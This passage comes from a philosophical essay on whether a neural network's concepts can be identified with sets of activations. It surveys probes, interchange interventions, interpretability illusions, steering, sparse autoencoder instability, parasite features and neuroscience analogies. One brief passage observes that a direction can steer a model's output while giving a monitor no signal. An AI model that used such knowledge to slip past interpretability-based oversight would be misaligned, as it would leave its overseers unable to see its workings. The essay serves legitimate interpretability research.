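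They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but small nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe predicted a different state there. They did this in several consecutive layers because, after an edit to a single layer, the next one partly restored the original board using unedited activations from earlier moves.

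If the edited board has *N* legal moves, the model's *N* most probable moves should be those moves. The researchers counted each illegal move included in the model's top *N* and each legal move left out. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later used the same measure for a simpler edit, which adds a fixed direction to the activations in every layer.

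| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that could occur | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc, giving a board that could not occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are the most impressive case because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the model could not have learned from its training games which moves come next. After these edits, the model also predicts a whole set of moves, which is much harder to achieve than raising the probability of one word.

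Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and that player is black, or if neither is true, and a linear probe can't compute that kind of combination. The nonlinear probes could, so they detected colour accurately without revealing the simpler property of whose disc it was. The earlier edits worked because changing a disc from black to white at a given turn also changes whose it is. A successful edit therefore doesn't show which concept the activations represent.

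The predictions also depend on more than the model's representation of the board. From about halfway through a game, the model often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Towards the end of a game, most empty squares tend to be legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut. Even then, editing the board representation still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model runs several mechanisms side by side. This would fit *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), which attributes a "fractured understanding" to neural networks. On this view, networks capture real regularities, but often in variables that differ from the natural ones and with their competence spread over fragments that each work locally.

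*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to several other language models with new probing methods, which again test only whether a model contains information about the board. Whether a model uses that information seems to depend on its depth. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, reports a study by Hazineh and colleagues in which deeper models used the board representation in their middle layers, while shallow models did not.

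Millière and Buckner are cautious about extending the Othello results to ordinary language models, for which shortcuts may be easier to learn than a model of the world. They describe one experiment on text that comes closer, by Belinda Li and colleagues. It used two stories about beakers of coloured liquid, one in which someone empties the first beaker and one in which someone empties the second. The researchers replaced the first story's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second story. The combined activations matched no real text but implied that both beakers were empty. The model's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than when it continued either story alone, though not always. As with "were" in the earlier example, neither input produces this outcome by itself.

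### An effect through an unused direction

A swap along a direction can change the output even though the network never used that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion, and a layer with two neurons is enough to produce it. Let

*h* = (*c*, *d*)

where *c* is 1 if the subject is singular and 0 if it is plural. The rest of the network reads only *d*, and *d* is always 0. So *c* tracks the concept but has no effect, while *d* could have an effect but never varies.

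Take a plural base, with *h* = (0, 0), and a singular source, with *h* = (1, 0). Swapping *c* alone gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same because nothing reads *c*. Swapping *d* alone replaces 0 with 0. Now swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along *v* is 1/√2 and the base's is 0, so the new vector is

*h*′ = (0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The later layers now receive 0.5 instead of 0, so the output changes. The diagonal direction is connected with the concept through *c* and affects the output through *d*, so swapping along it links the concept to the output. Swapping the whole vector gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output.

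Testing on new sentences would not reveal the problem, because *c* reliably tracks the subject's number and the diagonal swap would therefore work on any sentence. It would also work in reverse, since putting a plural value into a singular sentence turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). An alignment search selects for directions that change the output in the intended way, so it could easily find this one.

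Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model, on the earlier task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The direction was inside an MLP and seemed to encode the positions of the names, although previous work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. An MLP adds its output to the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer. Its inner layer typically has several times as many neurons as that list has entries, so a large share of the directions in the inner layer have no effect on anything later. This makes MLPs especially prone to the illusion. In the same model, Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the main list that did carry the position information. They confirmed its role by tracing how other components used it, and they think directions there are less prone to the illusion.

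The illusion may also explain why researchers could change a fact in a language model by altering the weights of a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit of this kind. The edit can therefore work through a path that the model does not normally use, regardless of where the fact is stored.

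Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped invent alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

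The first argument has some force, as a different toy network shows. Suppose neurons *u* and *w* both equal *c*, and the later layers read *u* − *w*. Swapping *u* alone from a singular source into a plural base gives (1, 0), and the output changes. Yet *u* has the same make-up as the diagonal direction. It is half the sum *u* + *w*, which varies but has no effect, plus half the difference *u* − *w*, which has an effect but never varies. Here it seems reasonable to say that *u* marks a singular subject and *w* cancels it. Networks do contain components that cancel others, though usually only partly. The two toy networks differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so we can't decide which description is right from the algebra alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this second description, but reply that suitable directions probably exist in every MLP between two communicating components,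 and that it is implausible for all of these MLPs to contain real signals that happen to cancel.

The dispute matters less for the claim that certain activations *caused* a prediction. Swapping the whole layer has no effect under either description, so the layer's information about number made no difference to the verb. The reply can justify labelling *u* "singular subject", but *u* is still not the reason for "waves". The charge of artefacts doesn't rule out the problem either, since the toy case involves no training. It bears on how often the problem occurs, which has to be tested in particular models.

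Swapping the whole layer as well as the chosen direction is a sensible precaution. If only the narrower swap has an effect, the direction is suspect. This check is not conclusive, because another part of the network could compensate for the larger swap and hide its effect.

### Steering

Steering is simpler than an interchange intervention. Researchers choose a direction *v* and add some amount of it to the activations, whatever the input:

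*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Nanda and colleagues edited activations by adding a direction to them, and amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude did the same. If adding a direction makes "waves" more probable after every subject, the later layers must respond to that direction. But this doesn't show that the network ever uses the direction to represent whether the subject is singular or plural when its activations aren't edited.

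In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make this point by comparing steering with swapping. A successful interchange intervention gives the researcher some control over the network, but having control doesn't imply that an interchange intervention would work. Steering can push activations to values that no input produces. It can even act on an activation that is the same for every input, like that of neuron *d* in the first toy network. Swapping such an activation would change nothing.

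| Direction in the first toy network | Can a probe read the subject's number? | Does adding it change the output? | Does swapping along it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | Yes | No | No |
| *d* | No | Yes | No |
| Diagonal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diagonal direction passes all three tests, even though the network never sends the subject's number through this layer. So a good probe and successful steering, even together, are not enough to identify the route the network itself uses. The Othello edits are better supported than this toy case, partly because they used the main list of activations and partly because some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, as expected if the model builds its board from "mine" and "yours".

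A direction like *d* may be good enough for someone who only wants to change what a model does, but it would be useless for monitoring. A monitor that measured *d* would read 0 on every sentence, even though changing *d* reliably changes the verb.

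## Whether the tests pick out one set of activations

Speaking of *the* activations that are a network's concept assumes that there is only one such set. A direction can pass a probe, a steering test and a swap even though the network never sends information along it, so the wrong set can pass the tests. Several sets might also pass. If two different sets both passed every test for the concept of a singular subject, they couldn't both be the concept, because then they would be the same set.

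### Neurons, directions and curves

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about where a network encodes a piece of information: in particular neurons, in directions (or the flat regions that several directions span), or in regions of any shape.

Neurons inside an MLP are arguably special, because the function that damps activations acts on each neuron separately. But Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for neurons as indirect, such as the fact that trained networks contain a few neurons with abnormally large activations. Some neurons do carry meaningful information by themselves, like the one in Gemma that promotes plural verbs, but many others respond to unrelated things. Sutter and colleagues also tested neurons with swaps, repeating the equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are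 both equal or both unequal. For each variable of the algorithm, they built up a set of neurons by always adding the ones that most improved the match. These sets generally matched the algorithm less well than directions did.

A neuron is a direction with all its weight on one entry of the activation vector, so directions are the more general candidate. A single direction may still be too narrow. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle requires two directions, and both are needed to represent the order of the days, with Sunday next to Monday. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call such features linear but irreducibly many-dimensional. Their description seems better, since a researcher can swap the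 whole plane by the usual linear method.

Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception in small recurrent networks they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose size encoded its position. The vectors for the same symbol in second and fifth place therefore lay along one line, and no flat region represented fifth place alone. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a variable nonlinearly and uses it in that form. This is weaker evidence against such encodings than it may seem, because the language-model studies they survey all rely on the assumption that linear methods will find any variable the model encodes.

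### Autoencoder features from different training runs

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Tiwari and colleagues used to decompose their truth probe, produces a list of candidate directions at once. It is trained to rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. Many researchers hoped that the list would contain every feature the model uses. If it did, the list should not depend on the random numbers used to start training.

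The features an autoencoder finds vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and paired up the features. They counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good explanations, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", so a single training run misses features that a researcher would want to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder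 gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the weights that write a feature back. They also used shorter lists of features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that shorter lists overlap more. Both studies used a loose threshold for counting two features as the same, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees.

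The unstable features, which did not recur from run to run, had less effect on the model's predictions. They tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and they were active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this lower activity by removing four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the stable ones still harmed GPT-2's predictions more. The unstable features also shared a smaller region of activation space, and this region did recur, even though the individual directions did not. Two autoencoders can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions, so much of the disagreement between runs may be about which directions to use for the same region.

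A feature for singular subjects might well be among the stable ones, since the explanations of stable features mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions more often than those of other features. But if grammatical number lay in a region with no preferred axes, no single feature could represent it, and the only candidate left would be the whole region. A plausible explanation wouldn't settle which feature is the right one either, since Heap and colleagues obtained plausible explanations from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights.

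### Two algorithms in one small network

Swaps are a stricter test than autoencoders because they check what the activations do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes this test. They used networks small enough to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1.

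Several algorithms compute the XOR of *A* and *B*. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only *B* is 1 and whether only *A* is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

| *A*, *B* | At least one | Not both | Only *B* | Only *A* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
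| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms sort the inputs differently. The first stores the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but different values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second stores the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but different values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). To find out which concepts the network has, we would want to know which algorithm it uses.

Méloux and colleagues tested every set of neurons as a possible location for each algorithm's variables. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that every swap gave the result the algorithm required. Each algorithm had perfect alignments in several places. They also worked in the opposite order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute the function on their own and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, and a single part could have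 more than one valid interpretation.

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing, but usually because the explanations serve different purposes or differ in their level of detail. Here the purpose and the level of detail were the same. A network with six hidden neurons may be a poor guide to a language model, because an explanation of a language model has to account for much more behaviour, across millions of sentences. But a language model also has far more parts to which an explanation could be matched.

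### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables to sets of neurons. If researchers allow more flexible alignment maps, the problem becomes much worse. Sutter and colleagues considered maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, and proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as sentences can.
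- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that language models with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first, but this seems rare in practice.

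The theorem applies even to an absurd algorithm for subject-verb agreement. The algorithm counts the letters in the sentence so far and stores whether the total is odd or even. It then checks the stored value against the sentence, and gives the right verb if they match and the wrong verb if they don't. They always match in ordinary use, so the algorithm makes no mistakes, but swapping in the stored value from another sentence can make them differ. For example, "The man with the children" has 21 letters and "The man with the child" has 18, so copying "even" from the second sentence into the computation for the first should make the algorithm answer "wave". For any model that gets agreement right and meets the theorem's other assumptions, some alignment map makes every swap come out as this algorithm requires, even though nobody thinks language models work this way.

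The proof works because the map does the computation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we number the sentences. The map turns the activation vector of sentence *k* into the pair of codes (*k*, *k*), so each coordinate alone identifies the sentence. If "The man with the children" is sentence 1 and "The man with the child" is sentence 2, their activation vectors become (1, 1) and (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from sentence 2 into sentence 1 gives (2, 1).

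No sentence produces the pair (2, 1), so we can choose which activation vector it stands for when we translate back. The 2 means that the copied value is "even", and the 1 means that the original sentence has a singular subject and an odd number of letters. The algorithm would answer "wave", so we choose a vector that makes the network answer "wave". We do the same for every other mixed pair. The mixed pairs can be put in a numbered list, but uncountably many vectors lead to each answer, because a tiny change to a vector that produces "wave" by a clear margin leaves the answer the same. Every pair can therefore have its own vector, which keeps the map reversible. For algorithms with more steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier values forward.

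The network contributes very little here. It gives different sentences different activations and can give each answer, but whoever builds the map chooses which answer each swap produces. Even the assumption that the network solves the task matters only for runs without a swap, where the network's own answer is left unchanged.

### Maps that work on random networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes, and tested them on new examples. They used the equality task and the names task, in which a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". The algorithm for the names task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

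| Network | Does it solve the task? | Accuracy of swaps with a complex map |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on the equality task | Yes | Close to perfect in all three layers |
| The same network with random weights | No | Over 80% in the first layer |
| Pythia models from 31 to 410 million parameters, random weights | No | Perfect or nearly so |
| Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | No | Lower than with random weights, though they still aligned |

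The first row undermines the earlier conclusion, drawn from linear maps, that the results of the two equality checks fade after the first layer. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared, so the location of a variable depends on which maps the researcher allows.

Only one algorithm failed, the one that stores the identity of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the object's identity, but that the map was too small to use it.

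The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the names task around step 3,000. A map with eight layers achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. The equality task showed the same trend. As a network learns a task, a simpler map seems to be enough to reach high accuracy.

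### An older argument about computation

The philosophers Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that on a naive view of what it takes to run a program, almost anything runs almost any program. Suppose a program passes through the states *X*, *Y* and *X*, while a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 70 and then to 60. If we label 80 and 60 degrees "*X*" and 70 degrees "*Y*", the tea has gone through the program's states in the right order. The match comes entirely from our choice of labels, just as the match in the proof comes entirely from the alignment map.

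Chalmers replied that a system needs more than a matching sequence of states to run a program. It must have separate parts for the components of the program's state, and those parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. This seemed to rule out cases like a cup of tea, which has no part that we could alter to make the rest of the "program" run differently. Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is a stronger version of the old argument, because the network has separate variables under the chosen map, and altering one of them always has the right effect.

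They nevertheless accept the result. In their account, a system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted translations, if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of one of those translations of the system. They are willing to allow any class. On the view that causal explanations describe what would happen if we changed something, even a contrived translation is a perfect guide to controlling the system. Excluding it as "unnatural" would require a further theory of which divisions of a system are natural, or a theory of representation that doesn't depend only on causal roles.

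Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the equality task that stores whether the left pair is equal and also stores the final answer. It never stores whether the right pair is equal, but we can work that out, because the right pair is equal exactly when the two stored values are the same. A translation can therefore turn this circuit into one that checks each pair separately, but interventions on the translated version are strange. To set its left check to "equal", an experimenter has to fix the first stored value and also replace the rule that computes the second. Many people would deny that the circuit uses the two-check algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think that it does, and that we are bothered by saying so because it would be a poor explanation of how the circuit succeeds.

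This is a reasonable way to use the word "implement", but it doesn't help identify a concept with a set of activations. If implementing an algorithm in this sense were enough to have the concepts in it, every model that handles agreement would also have a concept of an even number of letters and would use it to choose verbs.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The obvious remedy is to go back to linear maps. The next layer could pick out in one step whatever a linear map isolates, as with linear probes. The restriction also blocks the proof, since a linear map can't in general turn activation vectors into a catalogue of sentences. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps for researchers who have reason to believe the features they seek are linear. Such a reason is hard to find. When a linear search fails, the algorithm may be wrong or the encoding may be nonlinear, and the failure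 doesn't show which.

Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested pythia-1b for a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so a model that knows English should prefer "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Yet the paper found a linear map for a "gender" variable that controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Copying the variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more probable.

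Two coordinates are enough to see how this happens. Let *g* be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let *n* control the verb, which is "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. Every subject is singular, so *n* is always −1, and *g* has no effect on it. Now describe the same activations with new coordinates:

*a* = *g* and *b* = *n* − *g*

The man has *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, and the woman has *a* = 1 and *b* = −2. Copying *a* from the woman to the man gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Translating back gives *n* = *b* + *a* = 1, so the model predicts "are". The map has connected gender to the verb, although the two are not connected in the model.

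In the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, the direction that moved the output never varied in normal use. Here *n* can be the direction the model uses for number, so checking for dormant directions would not reveal the mistake. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if one direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, they prove the same for rotations. In the experiment, rotations alone had some effect but could not align the variable consistently. The map that succeeded was only slightly more flexible, since it added a linear change to two coordinates after the rotation.

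The gender case is harmless because nobody would propose that rule as a theory of English. Arithmetic is more worrying because other researchers had suggested that a model adding 27 and 64 stores whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map found it. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backups might explain why it fell so little. But the same information about carrying could also be made to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with a real carry variable.

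They propose checking how the model responds across the whole plane that the map found. For the gender rule and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that moved the output. For real subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, the two directions lined up, so the running example passes this check and the parasites fail it. Another safeguard is to limit how much a map can stretch vectors. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets such a limit in its definition of a representation, which admits only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If neither an alignment map nor its inverse could lengthen vectors, only rotations and reflections would remain. That would exclude the map for the gender rule in the toy example, but there could still be several alignments between one network and one algorithm.

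### Complexity and new inputs

Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalize their complexity, as they do with probes. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the debate about probes never settled how to do this either. Comparing the results with those from a model with random weights helps somewhat, much as control tasks do for probes. The eight-layer map that fits a trained Pythia model is uninformative because it fits an untrained one equally well. A linear map that fits only after the model has learned the task is better evidence. But linear maps sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

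Testing on new inputs looks more promising. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the names task on one set of names. It did well on new sentences containing those names, but its accuracy was low on other names. The test therefore has to change the right part of the input, which for agreement, as with probes, means using nouns and constructions that the map wasn't trained on.

This reply does not refute the theorem, which covers every possible input. Some map for the odd-or-even algorithm would pass on every sentence anyone could write. But nobody could find that map from a sample, because it is a lookup table, and its entries for some sentences can't be used to predict its entries for others. A map found from a few thousand sentences that also works on very different ones probably reflects something in the network.

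Geiger and colleagues base their answer on generalisation. A good explanation should tell us what a system will do next, because we see only a small part of what it does, we want to predict how further training will change it, and most tasks have no sharp boundaries. They imagine a child who has solved the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the two relations, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail, their concept was at best "the same expression", not "the same". The claim has some support in language models, where Huang and colleagues found that locating a model's variables with linear maps helped to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

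Geiger and colleagues are also reassured by how hard contrived maps are to find, and write that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn them. This matches the results only for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other equality algorithms and the names task, such maps could be learned and worked on held-out examples.

Testing how a network generalises can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. The "exclusive or" network had only four combinations of inputs, apart from a little noise, so researchers had no new ones to use in deciding between the two algorithms. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence always picks out a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart, and that its size depends on what researchers can vary. They describe a type of autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. If the pairs differ in the right ways,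 it provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. Pairs that change "man" to "men" in the running example have the same problem, because "man" is both the subject and the first noun. Adding pairs like "The child's teacher" and "The child's teachers" would leave fewer explanations in the class.

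## Where the comparison with the brain fails

Neuroscientists also have to choose between candidates that their experiments can't tell apart. Chalmers lists ten of the proposed correlates of consciousness, from 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex to levels of certain chemicals. Networks differ from brains in ways that change what methods borrowed from neuroscience can establish about a concept. Some of these differences support the claim that a concept is a set of activations, and others count against it.

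### Reports and labels

Researchers looking for a neural correlate start from an experience, which they learn about from the person having it. Chalmers describes the target as a *phenomenal property*, the property of having a certain kind of experience, such as feeling a throbbing pain. In a search for a network's concept of a singular subject, researchers start from their own label for a sentence. For example, a researcher reads "The man with the children", decides that its subject is singular, and looks for activations that occur with singular subjects.

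Labels are easier to check than experiences. Anyone who knows English can confirm that "man" is singular, so a researcher studying a network doesn't need a principle linking behaviour to experience. Experiments on consciousness have to assume such a principle without testing it, which makes any claim about a neural correlate less secure in this respect than the claim about the network.

But the researcher chooses the label for the activations, which weakens the claim to have identified a concept. A person who sees a butterfly during binocular rivalry can describe it, and the description may show that the experimenters chose the wrong category. When a language model predicts "waves", the prediction doesn't show whether the researcher has mistaken "singular first noun" for "singular subject", so the researcher has to think of the rival label and test for it.

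The rivalry experiments also relied on an experience that changed while the pictures stayed the same. Just running a network can't reproduce this, because the same text always produces the same activations. (A chatbot's answers vary because the program picks each word at random, according to the probabilities.) Comparing "man" with "men" changes both the text and the activations. To change the activations while keeping the text the same, a researcher has to intervene on them directly.

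### Lesions and exact edits

The greatest advantage of networks over the brain is that they are easier to intervene on. A stroke usually destroys many kinds of cell at once, along with fibres that pass through the area. Jonas and Kording (2017) note in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that researchers are only beginning to remove neurons one at a time, and only in simple nervous systems. The brain also reorganises after damage, so other regions may take over the damaged region's function. If a patient speaks normally a year after a stroke, the damaged area may still have been essential for speech before the stroke.

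A researcher can save a copy of a network, set one neuron to zero, run a sentence and then reload the original, so every test starts from the same intact network. Self-repair does occur within a run, but the researcher can record it as it happens. Chalmers left damaged brains out of his definition, but there is less reason to exclude ablations, since everything the network computed before the removed activation is unchanged. These differences from the brain make it much easier to show that certain activations caused a prediction.

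Exact access to a system is not enough to understand it, though. The best-known demonstration is a study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answers. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of animal behaviours.

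Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the simulated machine could still start each of three games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, which one game happened to need while it was starting and another did not. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", a kind of finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

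Recording from the transistors was no more helpful. Some of them switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as a neuron can respond to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording examined five of these transistors and knew that none was directly involved in setting that brightness. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game. Jonas and Kording also looked for the main patterns across all the transistors, and found some that followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Those signals are real, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

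A neuron whose removal disrupts subject-verb agreement might be no more specific to agreement than those transistors are to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by testing it on thousands of pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The study also didn't include anything like an interchange intervention, so its strong warning about lesions and recordings applies less strongly to swaps.

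### What the system is for

Whether an internal state carries useful information depends on what the system is trying to do. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls matters to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking for food. An experimenter has to guess the rat's goal, which may change.

We know a language model's first training objective exactly because programmers wrote it down. The model is trained to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This helps the claim about networks. If activations represent something only when they contribute to a task, as Harding and Shea hold, we need to know what the task is, and here we can find out without reconstructing an evolutionary history.

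Knowing the training objective doesn't settle which grammatical property an activation represents. The objective is to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If writers often put "are" after "The key to the cabinets", training would favour "are" there too. An activation that tracked the nearest noun would then sometimes be more useful for prediction than one that tracked the subject.

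Later training complicates the comparison further because it can produce abilities that nobody set out to create. Developers usually train a model on example conversations and on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied one such ability, noticing when researchers have added a concept to the model's activations. Before its later training, Gemma3-27B claimed to notice an addition about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, for which every stage is public, the ability was still missing after training on example conversations and appeared with the next stage, which used pairs of answers.

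No single topic in those pairs was responsible for the ability, since removing any one topic left it in place and training on any one alone produced it to some extent. The training objective was known at every stage, but the ability would have been hard to predict from it. Subject-verb agreement is a simpler case, because pythia-1b learned it early from next-word prediction alone. Later training does much to shape a concept like refusal, so the known objective is a less reliable guide to what the activations are for.

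### What a complete answer would leave open

Suppose neuroscientists found the neural correlate of pain and could match each of its states to a kind of pain. They would know which cells fire when someone is in pain, but they could still ask why it hurts. Chalmers treats what such a correlate would explain and whether consciousness is reducible to it as two further questions.

Suppose researchers could predict a network's mistakes and show how it finds the subject of a sentence, registers whether it is singular or plural, and uses this to choose verbs and pronouns. It is hard to see what would be left to ask about whether the network has the concept of a singular subject. Perhaps having the concept is simply being able to do these things in the right way.

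This makes the question about concepts much easier to answer than the question about consciousness. But it supports the claim that the network has the concept, not that the concept is identical to certain activations, since other activations could fill the same role.

Some philosophers would reject the contrast. Putnam held that pain is also a functional state, so on his view a full account of its role would explain pain as completely as it would explain a concept. Others think a concept requires more than a role inside a network, such as contact with the things it applies to. This second objection is weaker for grammatical number than for the concept of a butterfly, because grammatical number applies to the sentences the network processes.

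### Responding to a concept or to what comes with it

Despite these differences, in networks as in brains, a strong response to examples of a concept is poor evidence of a response to the concept itself. *Concept cells* are the most striking possible exceptions. Quian Quiroga and colleagues described them in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). Doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the temporal lobes of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures began, and the electrodes recorded while the patients looked at pictures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

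A cell that responds to both photographs of Halle Berry and her written name seems to respond to the person rather than to any visual feature, since the two look nothing alike. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude is similar in this way. But researchers can show a patient only so many pictures, and the cell may respond to others they never tried. Its activity might also follow recognition, as a memory would, instead of producing it. It is also hard to believe that the cell *is* the concept, because the patient would presumably still know who Halle Berry is after losing it.

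With brain scans, researchers can test many more concepts, though at a much coarser scale. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers usually locate a concept by finding the voxels that respond most strongly to pictures of it. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, checked how often this method finds voxels that respond to something else in the pictures. They took 260 concepts and used image generators to produce three kinds of picture for each:

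- pictures that show the concept, such as a person surfing;
- pictures of related things without it, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing;
- edited copies in which the concept is gone and the rest stays the same, such as a sign with shapes in place of its writing.

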